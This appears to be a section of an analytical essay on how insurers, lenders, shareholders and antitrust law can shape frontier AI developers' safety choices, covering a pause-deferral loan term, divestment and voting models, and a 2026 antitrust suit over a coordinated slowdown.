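An insurer can demand inspections before it agrees to pay for accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay punitive damages when a small accident shows that they risked a much larger one. He also wanted the law to require liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to charge careless developers more. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, who founded an insurance start-up, made a similar case in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), pointing to fire insurers that had improved building standards.

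Insurers cannot price a catastrophe that has never happened, and the largest losses would exceed what they could pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million, although one of its sources thought the figure was lower. A year later, OpenAI's revenue was more than $300 million every three days. Unless the law makes insurance compulsory, a developer with billions in cash can refuse an insurer's demands and cover its ordinary losses itself.

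Public filings inform investors but don't give them power over a company's decisions. Anthropic's S-1 disclosed its compute commitments and a delay in pretraining, and false statements in it could lead to lawsuits. The SEC could require more disclosure, as it did in 2023 when it made listed companies report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. Under a similar rule for dangerous model behaviour, investors would have learned about incidents sooner. OpenAI has avoided most disclosure duties by staying private, and a listed company can protect itself with very broad warnings. Anthropic may also make fewer precise safety promises if it faces lawsuits over them.

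### A loan that allows a safety pause

Lenders could also make pausing cheaper. Some governments already have loans that let them delay payments after a natural disaster, and Grenada used such a term after Hurricane Beryl in 2024. A version for AI developers might work like this:

- The developer can defer half of its loan and computing payments for up to six months if it stops all training runs above an agreed size.
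- The contract names the test results or incidents that qualify. An independent evaluator confirms both the danger and the pause.
- The deferred payments carry 11% interest, if the ordinary rate is 9%.
- The company pays no dividends and buys back no shares until it has caught up.

The hypothetical developer in the first section had $3 billion of committed payments a month and ran out of cash after a six-month pause. Deferring half of those payments would let it keep $9 billion, and its cash would never fall below $1.2 billion. It could repay the $9 billion, plus about $3.6 billion in interest, three and a half years after the pause began.

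The term creates a moral hazard, meaning that protection from a cost encourages people to take more risk or make false claims. A government can't control hurricanes, but a developer decides when to pause. A company with plenty of cash would gain little by cheating. If Anthropic deferred $4 billion for a year at 11% when it could borrow at 9%, it would lose $80 million on the financing alone. A company close to bankruptcy that couldn't borrow elsewhere would pay 11%, and could call its cash shortage a safety concern. Lenders could limit the right to defer to companies with healthy finances, but those companies need it least.

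Even a healthy developer might claim a pause during weeks when it had planned no training because its chips were late. The qualifying events should therefore depend on the model's behaviour rather than the company's claims. A developer might also take less care early in training if it knew that a later pause would cost little. The higher interest rate reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Verification would be difficult because a cloud supplier can see that its chips are busy but may not know whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also split one large training run into several smaller ones. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and these evaluators could check training records. They would need to be independent of both the borrower and the lender. The borrower wants its payments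 deferred, while a lender such as Google or Amazon has its own AI models and might welcome a rival's delay.

Lenders sometimes let borrowers defer payment for commercial reasons. Anthropic pays no cash interest for now on Broadcom's notes for it. The interest compounds and is added to Anthropic's debt instead. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, interest would add $3.8 billion to the debt in the first year. Broadcom can wait for payment because the notes fund the rent on chips that it helps to supply.

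### How little refusing to invest changes

Investors who avoid a company hope to make its capital more expensive. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). When some investors sell, others buy the shares at a slightly lower price because they want a higher return for the additional risk of holding more of the company than they otherwise would.

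The size of the effect depends mainly on how much of investors' wealth refuses, how large the targeted companies are, and how closely their returns follow those of other shares. In a simple version of the model, the rise in the return that investors require is

Δ*r* = *P* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × *w* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *v*.

*P* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. *γ* is the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse to invest in the targeted companies, and *w* is those companies' share of the market. *ρ* is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. *v* is the variance of their returns divided by the market's, which allows for companies that are riskier than average.

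Suppose investors target one frontier developer that makes up 2% of the market. Its share price is twice as volatile as the market, so *v* is 4. Let *P* be 5% and *ρ* be 0.6. For the last column, suppose also that investors originally require a 15% return and expect profits to grow by 8% a year forever.

| Wealth that refuses to invest | Rise in required return (percentage points) | Fall in the company's value |
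|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.26 | 3.5% |
| 80% | 1.02 | 12.8% |

Even if half of all investors' money avoided the developer, its value would fall by less than Anthropic's share price moves on a typical day. Berk and van Binsbergen found that existing socially motivated investors had raised the targeted companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They calculated that such investors would need to hold more than 80% of all wealth to raise it by more than one percentage point.

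A boycott of the whole industry would have a larger effect. If AI companies made up 40% of the market, with *ρ* at 0.8 and *v* at 1.5, a boycott by 20% of investors would raise the required return by 0.27 points, more than four times the rise for the single developer. But few funds could avoid 40% of the market without taking much more risk.

The model also assumes that many investors are ready to buy. Private developers depend on a much smaller group, and if SoftBank had refused to fund OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI might have struggled to replace the money quickly. The calculation is therefore most convincing for listed companies. One refusal could prevent a training run at a young laboratory with few possible backers.

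Raising the cost of capital can also increase the harm it is meant to reduce. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing costs rose. An AI developer short of money might similarly cut safety research before cutting the work that brings in sales.

### Selling shares or keeping them to vote

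Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales concluded in *Exit versus Voice* (2022) that shareholder voting leads to the best result for society if most shareholders care at least slightly about other people. Selling shares does so only if everybody cares a great deal.

The difference comes from what each investor gives up. Suppose a company can prevent harm worth *H* to other people by giving up *C* in value. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company and gives other people's welfare a small weight *λ* supports the change if

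*λ*(*H* − *C*) > *sC*.

In the earlier valuation example, a six-week delay cost Anthropic's shareholders $27 billion. If the delay also prevented $100 billion of expected harm, a shareholder with $10,000 of shares would lose about $163, while society as a whole would gain a net $73 billion. If her vote decided the result, she would support the delay even if she valued a stranger's dollar at a hundred-millionth of her own. If she sold her shares instead, another investor would buy them and training would almost certainly continue.

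This result depends on shareholders being able to win a vote. Founders control Meta, Alphabet, Anthropic and SpaceX, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors. Fund managers usually cast the votes, and they may have to put their clients' returns first. Shareholders would also have to agree on the value of *H*, but even experts disagree about whether a delay would reduce the danger or give a less careful company the lead. Broccardo and colleagues found that selling works better than voting when most investors are purely selfish. At companies where outsiders cannot win a vote, selling may be their only option, even if it achieves little.

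### Proposals to use investors' influence

Berk and van Binsbergen advised socially minded investors to buy shares and use the control that comes with them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund took a milder approach in 2023, when it published expectations asking the boards of companies it invests in to understand AI and take responsibility for its risks. The fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies, so it gains more from a stable world economy than from any one developer's success. In the same year, more than 30 venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments, organised by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs, to encourage start-ups to test their AI products and assess the risks.

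Investors can try to influence AI developers without waiting for a law, across borders and while a company is still small. A serious obstacle is that a developer can usually choose an investor who sets fewer conditions. Anthropic accepted Gulf money despite its misgivings, and DeepSeek's founder kept control while Chinese investors offered more money than he wanted. Alphabet and Meta can also pay for large training runs from their own profits.

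Many of the investors with the most influence profit from speed. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build larger models, so it is unlikely to propose a safety condition. Amazon's position is more mixed. A short pause would not reduce the minimum that Anthropic must pay it for computing, so Amazon would lose mainly on its Anthropic shares. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, citing TechCrunch, puts Amazon's stake after the IPO at 14.7%, which would lose about $4 billion in the six-week example. Amazon also has no founder with a majority of the votes, and its shareholders could ask it to attach safety conditions to the money it gives other developers, though this would be less direct than voting at Anthropic or OpenAI.

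### The antitrust lawsuit

Developers fear falling behind if they slow down alone, so an investor would be most useful if it could persuade several of them to slow down together. Competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

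The plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace and the leaders of the other three publicly supported him. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their argument that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite the July statement by laboratory employees calling for international help to slow development. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety.

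US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, so the plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed. Several executives praising the same essay may not be enough. The companies' later behaviour also looks more like separate decisions than coordination. OpenAI paused training after its own incidents, Anthropic delayed one run two months later, and Google announced no comparable pause.

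If a court did find an agreement, safety might be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the association could not justify its ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman thought OpenAI could begin without one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

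Investors could face similar claims. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce production. The managers denied it, but in August 2025 a judge let most of the case continue. Funds that jointly pressed Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic to train fewer models could expect the same accusation.

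A single bank that wrote the same pause term into its loans to several developers would probably be safer than a group of banks that agreed to do so. But a developer that disliked the term could avoid it more easily, by borrowing from another bank.
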